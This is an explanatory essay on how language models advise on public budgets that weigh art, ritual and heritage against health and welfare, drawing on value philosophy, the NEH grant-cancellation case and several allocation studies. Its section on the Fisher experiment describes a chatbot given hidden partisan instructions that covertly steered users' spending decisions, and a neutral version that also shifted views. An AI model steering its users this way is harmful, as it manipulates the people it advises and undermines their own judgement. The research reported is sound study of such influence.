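# How AI policy advisors weigh art, ritual, leisure and heritage against measurable welfare

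## What are goods with no instrumental payoff, and what is an AI policy advisor?

Public bodies divide limited money between things people value for their own sake, such as art, ritual, leisure and heritage, and things that make people healthier, richer or safer. Officials can now ask about these choices using language models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, which are AI systems trained on text that respond in words to questions and instructions. A language model acts as an AI policy advisor when someone asks it to recommend a policy, rank projects or divide a budget, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

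A town with £2 million to spend could restore a disused chapel with a medieval wall painting, keep up an annual procession that will otherwise lapse, open its park on Sundays, or fund a clinic, but it cannot afford all four. An official can produce figures for the clinic, such as patients seen and years of healthy life gained. Governments routinely count benefits like these, along with income and reported life satisfaction, and together they make up measurable welfare. The chapel, the procession and the park also have some countable benefits, such as visitors' spending and walkers' exercise, but few of the people who want them would give those as their reason.

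### Valuing a thing for its own sake

A thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about, and final value for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the question of why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, which may be good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something we can only say "just is" good, and that thing is good for its own sake.

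The clinic sits low on such a chain. It is good because it treats people, and treatment is good because it restores health. The chain ends in people's lives going well, which matters for its own sake if anything does, so the clinic's supporters are also defending something of final value. They have an advantage because officials can measure the steps in between.

Many writers say "intrinsic value" when they mean final value. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this confuses two questions. The first is whether we value a thing as an end or as a means to something else. The second is whether its value comes from the thing itself, which makes it intrinsic, or from some other source, which makes it extrinsic. People can therefore value something as an end even though its value depends on circumstances outside it. Her best-known example, which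 Tucker quotes at length in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, is a mink coat. Nobody would think about coats if human beings did not feel the cold, yet people who want mink will not swap it for a plastic parka that keeps the cold out better. She made the same point about enamelled frying pans, which people may value for their own sakes, but only if the pans are useful.

Suppose the procession is good only because townspeople enjoy it. Someone who treats "extrinsic" and "instrumental" as synonyms will infer that the procession is only a means to enjoyment, and that a funfair producing equal enjoyment for less money would do as well. Korsgaard argues that this inference fails. Even if the procession's value depends on people caring about it, they may still care about it for its own sake.

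Heritage is hard to classify even under this scheme. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, observed that a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, which is neither valuing it for itself nor valuing it for anything it does. Tucker examines a similar case, the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Other philosophers had given the pen as an example of something with final value. Tucker replies that the pen matters because of what it helped to bring about, which matters because freedom from slavery is good. The pen's value therefore derives from the value of something else, which final value is not supposed to do. Tucker calls the pen's value sentimental.

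On that reasoning, a chapel that matters because generations of townspeople married and mourned there would also have sentimental value. A council doesn't need to settle the classification to divide a budget. It can use "final value" more loosely, to cover whatever people value apart from its effects, because whichever label is correct, a full list of the effects of restoring the chapel will omit the reason for restoring it.

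### Good, but good for whom?

The chapel may be good because it is good for the people who love it, but Susan Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-nothings*, denies that all value works this way. Her example is Gerrit Dou, one of many fine Dutch painters of the seventeenth century. Had Dou become a chemist, collectors and museum visitors would have looked at other Dutch paintings, learned as much and been as happy. Arguably nobody would have been worse off, but Wolf thinks it would still have been a great shame.

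Dou's paintings do delight people, and Wolf accounts for this by distinguishing two senses of "good for". In the ordinary sense, a dermatologist is good for her patients because she cures their acne. In what Wolf calls the robust sense, she is good for them only if they would otherwise have gone untreated, and in a popular specialty another competent doctor would have taken her place. Economists apply a similar test when they compare a project with what would have happened without it. By that test, one painted chapel in a county full of them might add almost nothing.

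Wolf's other argument is about whether art is valuable because it benefits people. Readers seem to enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than *Middlemarch*, so if enjoyment made books valuable, *The Da Vinci Code* would be the better book. Someone might answer that *Middlemarch* also benefits readers through its subtle characters and its insight into society. Wolf suggests that contact with those qualities is a benefit because they are already good. She does not think art would matter without people, and sees nothing further to regret in the loss of the Louvre if humanity were gone. She also concedes that she has no explanation of what makes beauty good if benefit does not.

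Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, takes the opposite view, that everything good must be good for someone, as a carrot is good for a rabbit but not for a cat. Her argument creates a problem for anyone who adds up benefits across people, even though it may seem to support the clinic. Suppose Adam and Bella each have six units of happiness, and moving some chocolate from Adam to Bella leaves him with five and her with nine. The total rises from 12 to 14, but the change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and there is no third person for whom the higher total is better. Korsgaard leaves room for other reasons to help many people instead of one. Still, if she is right, using total healthy years as a measure of good needs as much philosophical defence as valuing the chapel does.

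Ben Bramble gives the most direct reply to Wolf in *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*. Bramble argues that for almost every great work, there are some people for whom no substitute would have done as well, and offers the songs of the harpist Joanna Newsom as a personal example. Bramble adds that great works give kinds of pleasure available nowhere else, so people who never read *Barchester Towers* miss something even if they spend the time just as happily on another novel. This argument is persuasive about works with devoted admirers, but less persuasive against Wolf's claim that such pleasures are a response to value that is already there, since both could be true.

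The dispute matters less for the town than it might, because official statistics mostly track welfare in a narrow sense. In a note, Wolf distinguishes this narrow sense, in which something adds to your welfare if it helps you live a long and healthy life, from a wide one that also includes such things as the enjoyment of what is excellent. Bramble's unrepeatable pleasures would barely show up in the statistics, perhaps only in surveys of life satisfaction, and Wolf's excellence would not show up at all.

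### When the payoff exists but is not the reason

"No measurable benefit" can therefore describe different kinds of projects. Some may have no payoff. If Wolf is right, saving one more good painting can be worthwhile even if no one ends up better off. Other projects have a payoff that nobody has measured. The Sunday park might give company to people who live alone, and a survey could find out. Until somebody runs the survey, an advisor should leave that entry in the council's table blank, because entering zero would be a factual error.

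Another mistake is to judge a good by a payoff that has been counted but has little to do with why people care about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* gives the example of a sculpture that makes a good doorstop. Testing how well it holds a door would tell us nothing about its value as art.

In *Museums as Policy Tools*, Pin, Rozzi and Stringhi (2026) report an experiment at Santa Maria della Scala, a museum in Siena whose building was a hospital from the Middle Ages until 1995. They recruited 388 students for 45-minute guided tours, who did not know beforehand which of two tours they would get. In half of the 16 sessions, a guide showed them the sculptures of the Fonte Gaia, a fifteenth-century fountain, and talked about art and restoration. In the other half, a guide took them to the Pilgrim's Hall, where frescoes show hospital staff tending the sick, handing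 out alms and receiving pilgrims. Neither guide mentioned migration or any other present-day cause. Afterwards, each student could donate any part of a €20 fee to a refugee charity, a bird-protection charity or both.

Students who had seen the hospital frescoes gave €1.29 on average, compared with €1.04 for students who had taken the fountain tour. The share who gave anything was also higher, at 26 per cent compared with 19 per cent. The extra money came only from women and went to the refugee charity. The students' answers to survey questions about immigration did not change.

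The finding is fragile. One guide led every fountain tour and another led every hospital tour, so the guides may account for some of the difference. Pin and colleagues also excluded from their main analysis three students who had given away the whole €20, under a rule they had not registered in advance. When those students are included, the effect on total giving weakens, and in one version of the analysis it is no longer statistically significant. Since both groups toured a museum, the comparison tests the effect of a tour's theme and cannot show whether museums make people generous.

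Even if the result holds, an extra 25 cents per visitor would raise only €2,500 from 10,000 visitors, which is too little to justify preserving a fresco cycle. The students also enjoyed the fountain tour more, rating it 9.47 out of ten against 8.63, so a manager who ranked the tours by donations would pick the one they liked less. Pin and colleagues propose themed tours as a low-cost addition to fundraising and volunteer drives, which is harmless enough. Using donations to justify the museum itself would be a problem, because the fountain would then look like the weaker exhibit.

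### How art, heritage, leisure and ritual differ

Wolf describes this happening in philosophy. When a university dean asks what the field is for, philosophers talk about clear writing and admission to law school. She accepts that these benefits are real, but worries that people who mention nothing else will stop noticing that philosophy has any other value. The same can happen with art. If the Dou example is sound, art is also fairly replaceable for viewers, since another good painting would do for most visitors, though the painting's admirers would disagree.

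Heritage is harder to replace. In the nineteenth century, Siena replaced the weathered originals of the fountain in its main square with copies. The copies serve the same purpose in the square, but the museum keeps the originals because a copy cannot acquire their past. Heritage also benefits people who never visit, since people will pay to keep a building they do not expect to enter. Economists include this benefit in non-use value.

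Leisure has an obvious beneficiary, such as the person in the park. Wolf mentions sports that people play for fun and not for their health. She treats this as a mild sort of valuing for its own sake, compatible with the view that sport is good because it is good for the player. Substitutes are often available, and another park or a cinema may do. Leisure can also be defended by its effects without losing much, since a person who walks on doctor's orders still gets the walk.

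Ritual fits badly into an assessment of measurable welfare. The people who walk in a procession may do so to honour a saint or their dead, neither of whom would be listed as beneficiaries. Its social effects, such as neighbours knowing one another, probably depend on people turning up for some other reason. A procession that a council organised to raise social cohesion would be a different event, and might not raise it. Even Bramble's generous account of pleasure has difficulty with ritual. Bramble holds that a pleasure that merely repeats an earlier one adds little or nothing in itself to the value of a life, but a yearly procession is supposed to be the same as last year's. Whether a town should give up any of these things to pay for a clinic is a separate moral question.

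### From text predictor to advisor

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The *persona selection model*, a short account by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes AI assistants as "grown", unlike ordinary programmed software. Developers don't write a specific rule about chapels, for example. The training text presumably includes council minutes, sermons, health economics and heritage campaigns, and a model that can predict all of these can also write like any of them.

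In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this explanation is. Some developers describe the character they want in a document called a constitution. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* stresses that developers use this document as an input to training, generating data from its principles, and that the model's eventual behaviour may differ from what they wrote.

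A finished model becomes an advisor through a prompt, the text that a user or organisation supplies. A council officer might write that the model is advising a small town, describe the four projects and their costs, and ask it to divide the £2 million and give reasons. The model then produces, a fragment of text at a time, the reply that its training makes likely for the Assistant. Unless the officer asks for a formula, this process need not contain any explicit weight for heritage or health, and an observer can only infer the weighting from the answers. The wording of the prompt also affects the answers. An officer who asks for "the most benefit per pound", or who supplies patient numbers for the clinic but no information about who walks in the procession, has decided a good deal before the model writes anything.

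## Are AI systems already used in decisions about culture and public money?

American officials have already used a chatbot to help choose which cultural projects would lose public money. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in total. Scholars and their associations sued, and the court made the government hand over many of its working records, so much about the process is now public.

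### How officials cancelled the humanities grants

In January 2025 President Trump issued an order against government diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. A February order set out a cost-cutting initiative for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff then reviewed the NEH's grants. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the staff used AI tools including ChatGPT to find grants that dealt with race, sex or ethnicity, especially those from the Biden administration.

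Officials using ChatGPT labelled *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, as DEI, according to *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026). The judge, Colleen McMahon, also looked at the reasons officials gave for cancelling three fairly ordinary heritage projects: a historic-site project about whaling, a transcription of Greek and Latin texts, and the digitisation of old recordings of Boston Pops concerts. She thought the reasons had nothing to do with the government's stated goals.

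People used the labels to decide which grants to cancel. DOGE staff took a central part in choosing them, and officials from several agencies worked through the grants in a shared spreadsheet, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, describes two spreadsheets that the court later released. One rates each grant's "DEI involvement" as high, medium, low or not applicable, and the other contains DOGE's own review. Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, sent the cancellation letters and wrote in one that the agency was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction".

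The government first produced only 23 documents from the NEH, which McMahon thought far too few to explain some 1,400 cancellations. She ordered a fuller search in December 2025, and the government produced about 3,700 documents in January. On 6 March 2026 the plaintiffs asked for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) says they had by then obtained depositions and records about the role of DOGE staff.

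McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She accepted that a government may choose its own message when it speaks for itself, but held that the First Amendment forbids officials to favour some viewpoints over others in a programme that supports other people's speech. She also held that officials had discriminated by political association when they singled out "Biden-era" grants, that sorting grants by race and sex violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that Congress had never given DOGE the power to cancel grants.

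Government lawyers had argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the government. McMahon rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to a catchphrase of the comedian Flip Wilson, whose character Geraldine blamed her misbehaviour on the devil. Her reasoning does not stop an agency from using a chatbot to review grants, but the agency remains answerable for what it does with the answers.

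The judge ordered the government to reverse the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. By the end of June the NEH had begun to restore grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August.

### Sorting grants and weighing them

The NEH case is weak evidence of how a language model values the humanities. Officials asked ChatGPT whether projects had to do with DEI, not whether a Greek transcription was worth its grant or whether the same money would do more good in a clinic.

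The money was not being redirected to a clinic. The government's lawyers defended the cuts partly as a way to reduce discretionary spending. The plaintiffs argued that the administration wanted the money for a National Garden of American Heroes, which would have been the first work of public visual art the NEH had paid for. If they were right, the money was moving from some cultural projects to another.

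It is also hard to know how many grants lost their funding because of the chatbot's labels. Collins reported that only about 40 of the Biden administration's grants were not cancelled. If officials meant to cancel nearly everything from that period, most of these projects would have lost their money whatever ChatGPT returned.

The case illustrates that a narrow question can hurt a cultural project as much as giving culture a low weight can. A reviewer who asks only about DEI has no place to record that a transcription is accurate or that nobody else is likely to save a set of decaying tapes. A council officer's one-sided prompt can have the same effect, though more innocently. In both cases, the model's output may not reflect any judgment about the worth of culture.

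Two advocates on the winning side defended the humanities by their effects, much as Susan Wolf's philosophers did when the dean asked what their subject was for. Joy Connolly, the president of ACLS, welcomed the ruling by calling the humanities the way "a democracy understands itself", and Paula Krebs of the Modern Language Association spoke of the need for human context in decisions about science, technology and health. If advocates usually write this way, a model trained on their press releases will learn instrumental arguments for culture, and perhaps few others.

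### Models that screen applications

Some funders use language models for more routine work. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses them to screen biomedical research proposals, according to Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. The models pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly check these before the foundation rejects them. Thelwall and colleagues add that governments sometimes use AI to help assess companies' applications for funding and citizens' requests for financial help, apparently faster and with no loss of accuracy.

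Broader claims about government use need more care. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) states that language models are helping policymakers around the world, from Chinese foreign policy to South Africa's parliamentary information systems, and that European citizens regard budget decisions as equally legitimate with or without a model's help. Its sources for both claims date from 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show how officials use today's chatbots.

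None of these examples involves a model dividing money between culture and anything else. A foundation that uses a model to screen only biomedical proposals has already decided to fund medicine. The town's choice between a chapel and a clinic is harder because no obvious criterion applies to both.

Even within a single field, models agree only loosely with experts. Thelwall and colleagues obtained 2,267 applications from 2023 to Britain's economic and social and its engineering and physical sciences research councils, along with the scores from expert reviewers and funding panel members. Because the applications were confidential, the team had to work inside a secure system with no internet connection, using models that anyone can download. They tried six small or medium-sized models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.

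Each model received the council's published criteria and the application's sections on vision and approach. The team asked for a score several times, varying the wording, and averaged the answers. The Gemma models produced ten scores per application.

The models gave higher scores than the expert reviewers, and their scores varied less. In the largest of the four funding rounds, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 out of six, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The largest Gemma model's scores averaged 4.86, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Thelwall and colleagues therefore ignored the raw scores and compared rankings, using a correlation that equals one when two rankings match exactly and zero when they are unrelated.

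The largest Gemma model did best, but its ranking agreed less with individual reviewers (an average correlation of 0.19) than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.24). Its correlation with the reviewers' average was higher, at 0.26, because averaging several reviewers smooths out their individual quirks.

The gap was much wider for panel members, whose scores correlated at 0.38 with one another's and at 0.14 with the model's. Some of the panel's agreement probably comes from shared information, since its members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. Thelwall and colleagues also report that, given two applications, someone who followed the model would choose the one the experts preferred between 57 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

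These figures may understate what a model can do. The experts could read sections on the team and the costs that the models were not given, and the leading commercial models are far larger than any in the test. But the low agreement among reviewers suggests that the experts' judgement is an uncertain standard, and a better model would not change that.

None of the applications came from an arts or humanities funding round, but the criteria are relevant to anyone thinking of using a model in one. For the engineering applications, the model had instructions to assess whether the work would advance understanding and to look for its potential benefits and "who the beneficiaries might be". Human reviewers use the same criteria, so the model did not introduce this concern with benefit. If an arts funder borrowed the wording, Wolf's Dutch painter could not easily name any beneficiaries, because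 arguably nobody would have been worse off without the painter.

Thelwall and colleagues recommend modest uses, such as screening out the weakest proposals, replacing one of several reviewers, or deciding on grants too small to justify an expert's time. They worry about models taking over completely. Experts sometimes favour a proposal because it responds to a new problem or because a field needs to keep its variety, and a model that scores each application separately may miss both. Applicants might also start writing for the model. For culture, the loss of variety seems the greater danger, since a funder might reasonably want to keep a declining craft alive even if every application from its practitioners scores slightly below the rest.

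### When a person keeps the final say

La Caixa has people check its models' rejections, and a town council would presumably want a person to make the final decision too. This is sensible, but an experiment by Fisher and colleagues suggests that the person may adopt the model's bias.

Researchers recruited 299 American adults online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant played a city mayor with leftover money to divide among public safety, education, veteran services and welfare. Participants made a first division, discussed it with a chatbot in at least three messages and then made a final division. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it argue as a liberal for some participants and as a conservative for others, while a control group talked to a neutral version. The researchers did not tell participants about the bias until the end.

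Participants tended to move their budgets towards the chatbot's politics. Some of the largest shifts came from people who disagreed with it. The table gives the average change between participants' first and final allocations, in percentage points of the whole budget, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Spending area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
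|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veteran services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

On a budget of £2 million, 5.7 points comes to £114,000, which could easily decide whether a procession survives. But people may revise a budget after any conversation, so comparing the shifts with the control group's is a better test. In that comparison, the Democrats' shifts on education and veterans are still clear, but those on public safety and welfare could be chance. The Republicans' shifts on public safety and education are also clear, while the effect on welfare is borderline and there is no clear effect on veterans.

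Knowing about AI gave little protection. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed less affected in only two of the eight combinations of party and spending area: Democrats' spending on veterans and Republicans' spending on safety. Neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard, and among eight comparisons, about one that strong would be likely to appear by chance. Knowledge of AI made a clearer difference in one part of a separate task, in which participants discussed unfamiliar political topics with the chatbot. Participants were not randomly assigned to know more or less about AI, so even that result may reflect some other difference between them.

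Noticing the bias did not measurably help either. Just over half of the people who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but their answers moved about as much as everyone else's. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Fisher and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4, to classify the arguments in the budget conversations, and checked a sample by hand. The liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they talked about different things. The conservative chatbot focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one on an equitable society and vulnerable residents. An advisor could therefore steer a council away from a chapel by talking at length about patients, without arguing against the chapel.

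Even a neutral chatbot may be harmful. In the task on unfamiliar topics, the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on subjects that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, without being instructed to. Participants asked for the chatbot's opinion more often when dividing the budget (48 per cent) than when discussing those topics (about 6 per cent), but the biased versions swayed people in both tasks.

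None of the four spending areas was cultural, and the researchers planted the bias deliberately. The experiment therefore measured how far a biased advisor can move a person, not how models divide a budget unaided. It also measured only the immediate effect on people who were deciding alone about an imaginary city. Real councillors have colleagues who will object, and residents who will complain if a procession loses its funding.

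## What do language models do when asked to divide a public budget?

No published experiment appears to have asked a language model to divide public money between culture and either health or help for people on low incomes. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) comes close, because it labels the projects in an imaginary budget by subject, including culture, education and health. But the prompt also includes residents' votes, and the model has to infer what they want from these votes. Any funding it gives to culture therefore reflects the residents' preferences and reveals little about how much weight the model itself gives culture.

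The closest evidence comes from allocation tasks, in which a model divides a fixed sum among named purposes. One research team had models divide national social spending, using a list with no category for culture. Another had models vote on city projects, a third of which were cultural. In both cases, the models' answers depended a good deal on how the question was designed.

### Forty-eight budgets for Spain and Germany

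In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had four models divide the social budgets of two countries. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok-4, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The prompt gave each model the role of public policy expert and a total budget of $390 billion for Spain or $1.2 trillion for Germany. It also described the country's main problems. Spain's were youth unemployment, a housing crisis, an ageing population, underfunded long-term care, regional inequality and rural depopulation. Germany's were ageing, the integration of more than two million refugees, the cost of the energy transition, housing shortages in large cities and the gap between east and west.

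The model then had to give a percentage to each of 72 budget lines, grouped into twelve areas such as health, pensions and the environment. The percentages had to add up to 100, and the model had to justify each one in a sentence or two. The researchers ran the prompt six times for each model and country in April 2026, which produced 48 budgets.

The models' allocations differed from rough shares of actual social spending based on Eurostat and OECD figures. Pensions and other support for older people receive 40 to 45 per cent of actual spending, but the models gave them an average of 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany. The models gave housing 8.7 per cent in Spain and 8.2 per cent in Germany, compared with an actual share of about 2 per cent. They also gave employment about twice its usual share and health about a third less than usual.

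These averages hide large differences between models. Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent of the Spanish budget, and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 per cent. Claude's and DeepSeek's budgets were the most alike, with a correlation of 0.99 in Spain, although the researchers had expected the Chinese model to differ from the American ones. GPT-4o was the outlier because it spread the money more evenly.

The same model could also give quite different budgets when asked more than once. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health ranged from 7 to 24 per cent, a difference of about $66 billion. Claude's six answers for Spanish pensions were all between 24 and 26 per cent, but its answers for Germany ranged from 15 to 26 per cent. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give a similar answer again.

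Only Claude changed its priorities much between the two countries, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each divided the two budgets in almost the same way. If models also give local details little weight in smaller budgets, a town with a medieval wall painting may get much the same advice as a town without one.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán used only six runs per model, and their significance tests seem to contain an error. The test compares every run of one model with every run of another and counts how often the first is higher. Six runs each make 36 comparisons, so the count cannot exceed 36, but they report 555 for Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions. They may have counted each of the five pension lines in each run as a separate observation, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The pension gap is clear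 without a test, because Claude's lowest Spanish figure was about three times GPT-4o's average, but smaller differences between the models are less reliable.

### Do the models mirror public debate?

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models are "mirrors of public debate rather than of fiscal reality". Pensions and hospitals absorb money because of commitments that governments made decades ago, while newspapers and politicians talk about rents and jobless young people. A model trained on what people write would learn the priorities of that debate. If this is right, the share a model gives culture would depend on how much people write about it, so a famous cathedral would do better than a procession known only to its participants.

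The explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers did not count news stories or otherwise measure public debate. Their prompts mentioned housing problems in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain, so the models may simply have been responding to the prompts. Migration also fits the explanation poorly. It is among the most argued-over subjects in European politics, and the German prompt mentioned refugees, but the models gave it an average of only 2.1 per cent in Spain and 3.5 per cent in Germany. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán attribute this to gaps in the training data, but they would still need to explain why public debate raised the share for housing and not for migration.

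The low figure for pensions may reflect missing information in the prompt rather than a view about pensioners. Spain spends about 12.6 per cent of its national income on pensions, or about $189 billion using the prompt's figures. The models set aside $60 billion on average, so a government that followed their advice would owe pensioners about three times what it had budgeted. But the prompt, as the researchers describe it, did not give current spending or say which payments the law requires. A model could reasonably have taken the task to be designing a welfare state from scratch. An official who wants usable advice would have to state existing commitments, and so would a council that has already signed a contract to repair its chapel.

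The comparison with real spending is also flawed because the reference shares cover only six areas: pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing. These shares add up to between 85 and 102 per cent, leaving little or nothing for education, justice or the environment, which were also on the models' list. A model that gave education a sensible share was therefore bound to fall short of the reference in at least one of the six areas.

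A fairer comparison uses only the five areas that appear in both lists, leaving out disability. The models gave these five about 60 per cent of their money. If that share is treated as the whole budget, the models give health 31 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in reality, and family gets about 10 per cent in both. So most of the apparent neglect of health and families comes from the mismatch between the lists. The models still give pensions only 26 per cent, compared with 49 per cent in reality, and they look even more generous on housing, at 15 per cent compared with 2 per cent.

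The results also do not describe the best models available, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were both well behind their developers' latest releases by April 2026. Repeating the experiment on newer models would take only a few dozen prompts.

### What the list decides in advance

The way the list is divided into lines may explain the housing result better than public debate does. A model that ignored the meaning of the 72 lines and split the budget equally would give each about 1.4 per cent. Housing, with seven lines, would receive 9.7 per cent, more than the models actually gave it. The table extends this calculation to the areas for which Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report averages. The pension and housing averages are for Spain.

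| Area | Lines on the list | Actual share of social spending | Average of the four models | Equal split across 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 5 | 40–45% | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| Health | 11 | 25–30% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| Children and family | 6 | 8–10% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Employment | 7 | 5–6% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 7 | 1–3% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

In all five areas, the models' average is closer to the equal split than to the middle of the actual range. The models gave pensions over twice the equal share and Spanish migration less than a third of it, so they did more than divide by 72. But a model that started near an equal split and then adjusted it would produce much of the same pattern. Researchers could check this by putting housing on one budget line and pensions on seven.

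The twelve areas did not include culture. The closest was "community and civic life", which had five lines. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán don't discuss what those lines cover, and they report little about the area except that the models differed on it and that, in Spain, Grok gave it more than any other model did. Even if one of the lines includes festivals or local clubs, the results don't show how a model would weigh a museum or a religious procession.

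The percentages had to add up to 100 across the listed lines, and none of those lines covered culture, so the models could not give any share to museums. Their answers therefore don't show that they thought culture was worth nothing. The researchers had a fair reason for the omission, since they adapted their list from an OECD classification of social spending. The mayors in Fisher and colleagues' experiment also had no cultural heading to put money under, so neither they nor the chatbot advising them could have funded a procession.

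An official can have a similar effect without leaving anything out, by changing how the projects are divided into lines. Suppose a town lists the chapel, the procession, the Sunday park and the clinic as four lines, and the model splits the £2 million equally, giving each £500,000. If the official divides the clinic into building, staff and equipment, the clinic gets three of six lines and £1 million, while the chapel's share falls to about £333,000. Grouping the other three projects as "culture and leisure" instead also gives the clinic £1 million. Real models will not divide the money quite so evenly, but GPT-4o came fairly close. In the Spanish budget, the average share it gave each line ranged only from about 0.4 per cent in justice to 1.8 per cent in pensions.

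More direct evidence shows that the other items in a prompt affect a model's judgement. *Judged in Company* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put several items in one prompt and shuffled which items appeared together. For judgements about harm and for grading, regrouping the items changed between 11 and 22 per cent of each main model's decisions, while rewording the instruction or renaming the labels changed at most 8.4 per cent. Regrouping had a much smaller effect on star ratings, at 2.9 to 3.9 per cent, and the researchers conclude that the other items matter most when a judgement is ambiguous. The choice between a chapel and a clinic is surely ambiguous, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with budgets.

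### Students and models vote in Zurich

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) did include cultural projects in its experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. The experiment started from the votes of 180 university students in an online exercise about Zurich. The students had an imaginary budget of 60,000 Swiss francs and 24 possible projects, eight each for culture, nature and transport. In each group, four projects cost 5,000 francs and four cost 10,000, so funding all the cultural projects would have used up the whole budget.

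The researchers then created 180 simulated voters with GPT-4 Turbo and another 180 with LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. In the main version, each voter chose exactly five projects. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a university student in Zurich and should pick what it would personally like, so it was imitating a student rather than advising a city.

Yang and colleagues report how much more or less the models supported each project than the students did. The table shows how many projects got more support from the models.

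| Type of project | More support from GPT-4 than from students | More support from LLaMA-2 than from students |
|---|---|---|
| Culture (8 projects) | 0 | 5 |
| Nature (8 projects) | 0 | 1 |
| Transport (8 projects) | 6 | 4 |

GPT-4 gave every cultural project less support than the students did, but this was not specific to culture, because every nature project also lost support, and by a larger average amount. The votes went instead to transport projects, especially those involving bicycles. GPT-4's support for free bike-repair workshops was 431 per cent higher than the students'. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was relying on a stereotype of what students want.

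GPT-4's votes spread across more kinds of project when each simulated voter was given a short description based on a real student's survey answers, including how much that student cared about culture, nature and transport. The correlation between GPT-4's overall ranking and the students' also rose from 0.39 to 0.54. However, the simulated voters followed their stated interests more closely than the real students did, who often voted for projects outside their own district and favourite category.

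LLaMA-2 seems to favour culture more, but price may explain this. Four of the five cultural projects it favoured were cheap, and the three it disfavoured all cost 10,000 francs. Yang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 generally preferred cheaper projects and also favoured those for children. Its support for a children's festival was 978 per cent above the students'. This may be partly because few students had voted for the festival, since the same increase is a larger percentage of a smaller number. For the same reason, these percentages cannot be added to give an overall share for culture.

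The cultural projects included a multicultural festival, a plant festival, a cooking workshop for children and a library that lends household items. The closest to art was a music studio, which received 39 per cent less support from GPT-4 than from the students and practically none from LLaMA-2. None of the projects involved restoring an old building or holding a religious or commemorative ritual. The cultural projects competed with trees and bike lanes, and no clinic was on the list.

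Yang and colleagues also printed a few of the models' explanations. In one, GPT-4 ranked a series of car-free Sunday festivals first because cultural events build community and reduce traffic. LLaMA-2 supported the same festivals partly because they would be fun with friends. GPT-4's reason is about effects, while LLaMA-2's is closer to why most people go to a festival. Single answers are weak evidence, but a larger collection of explanations could show which kind of reason models usually give.

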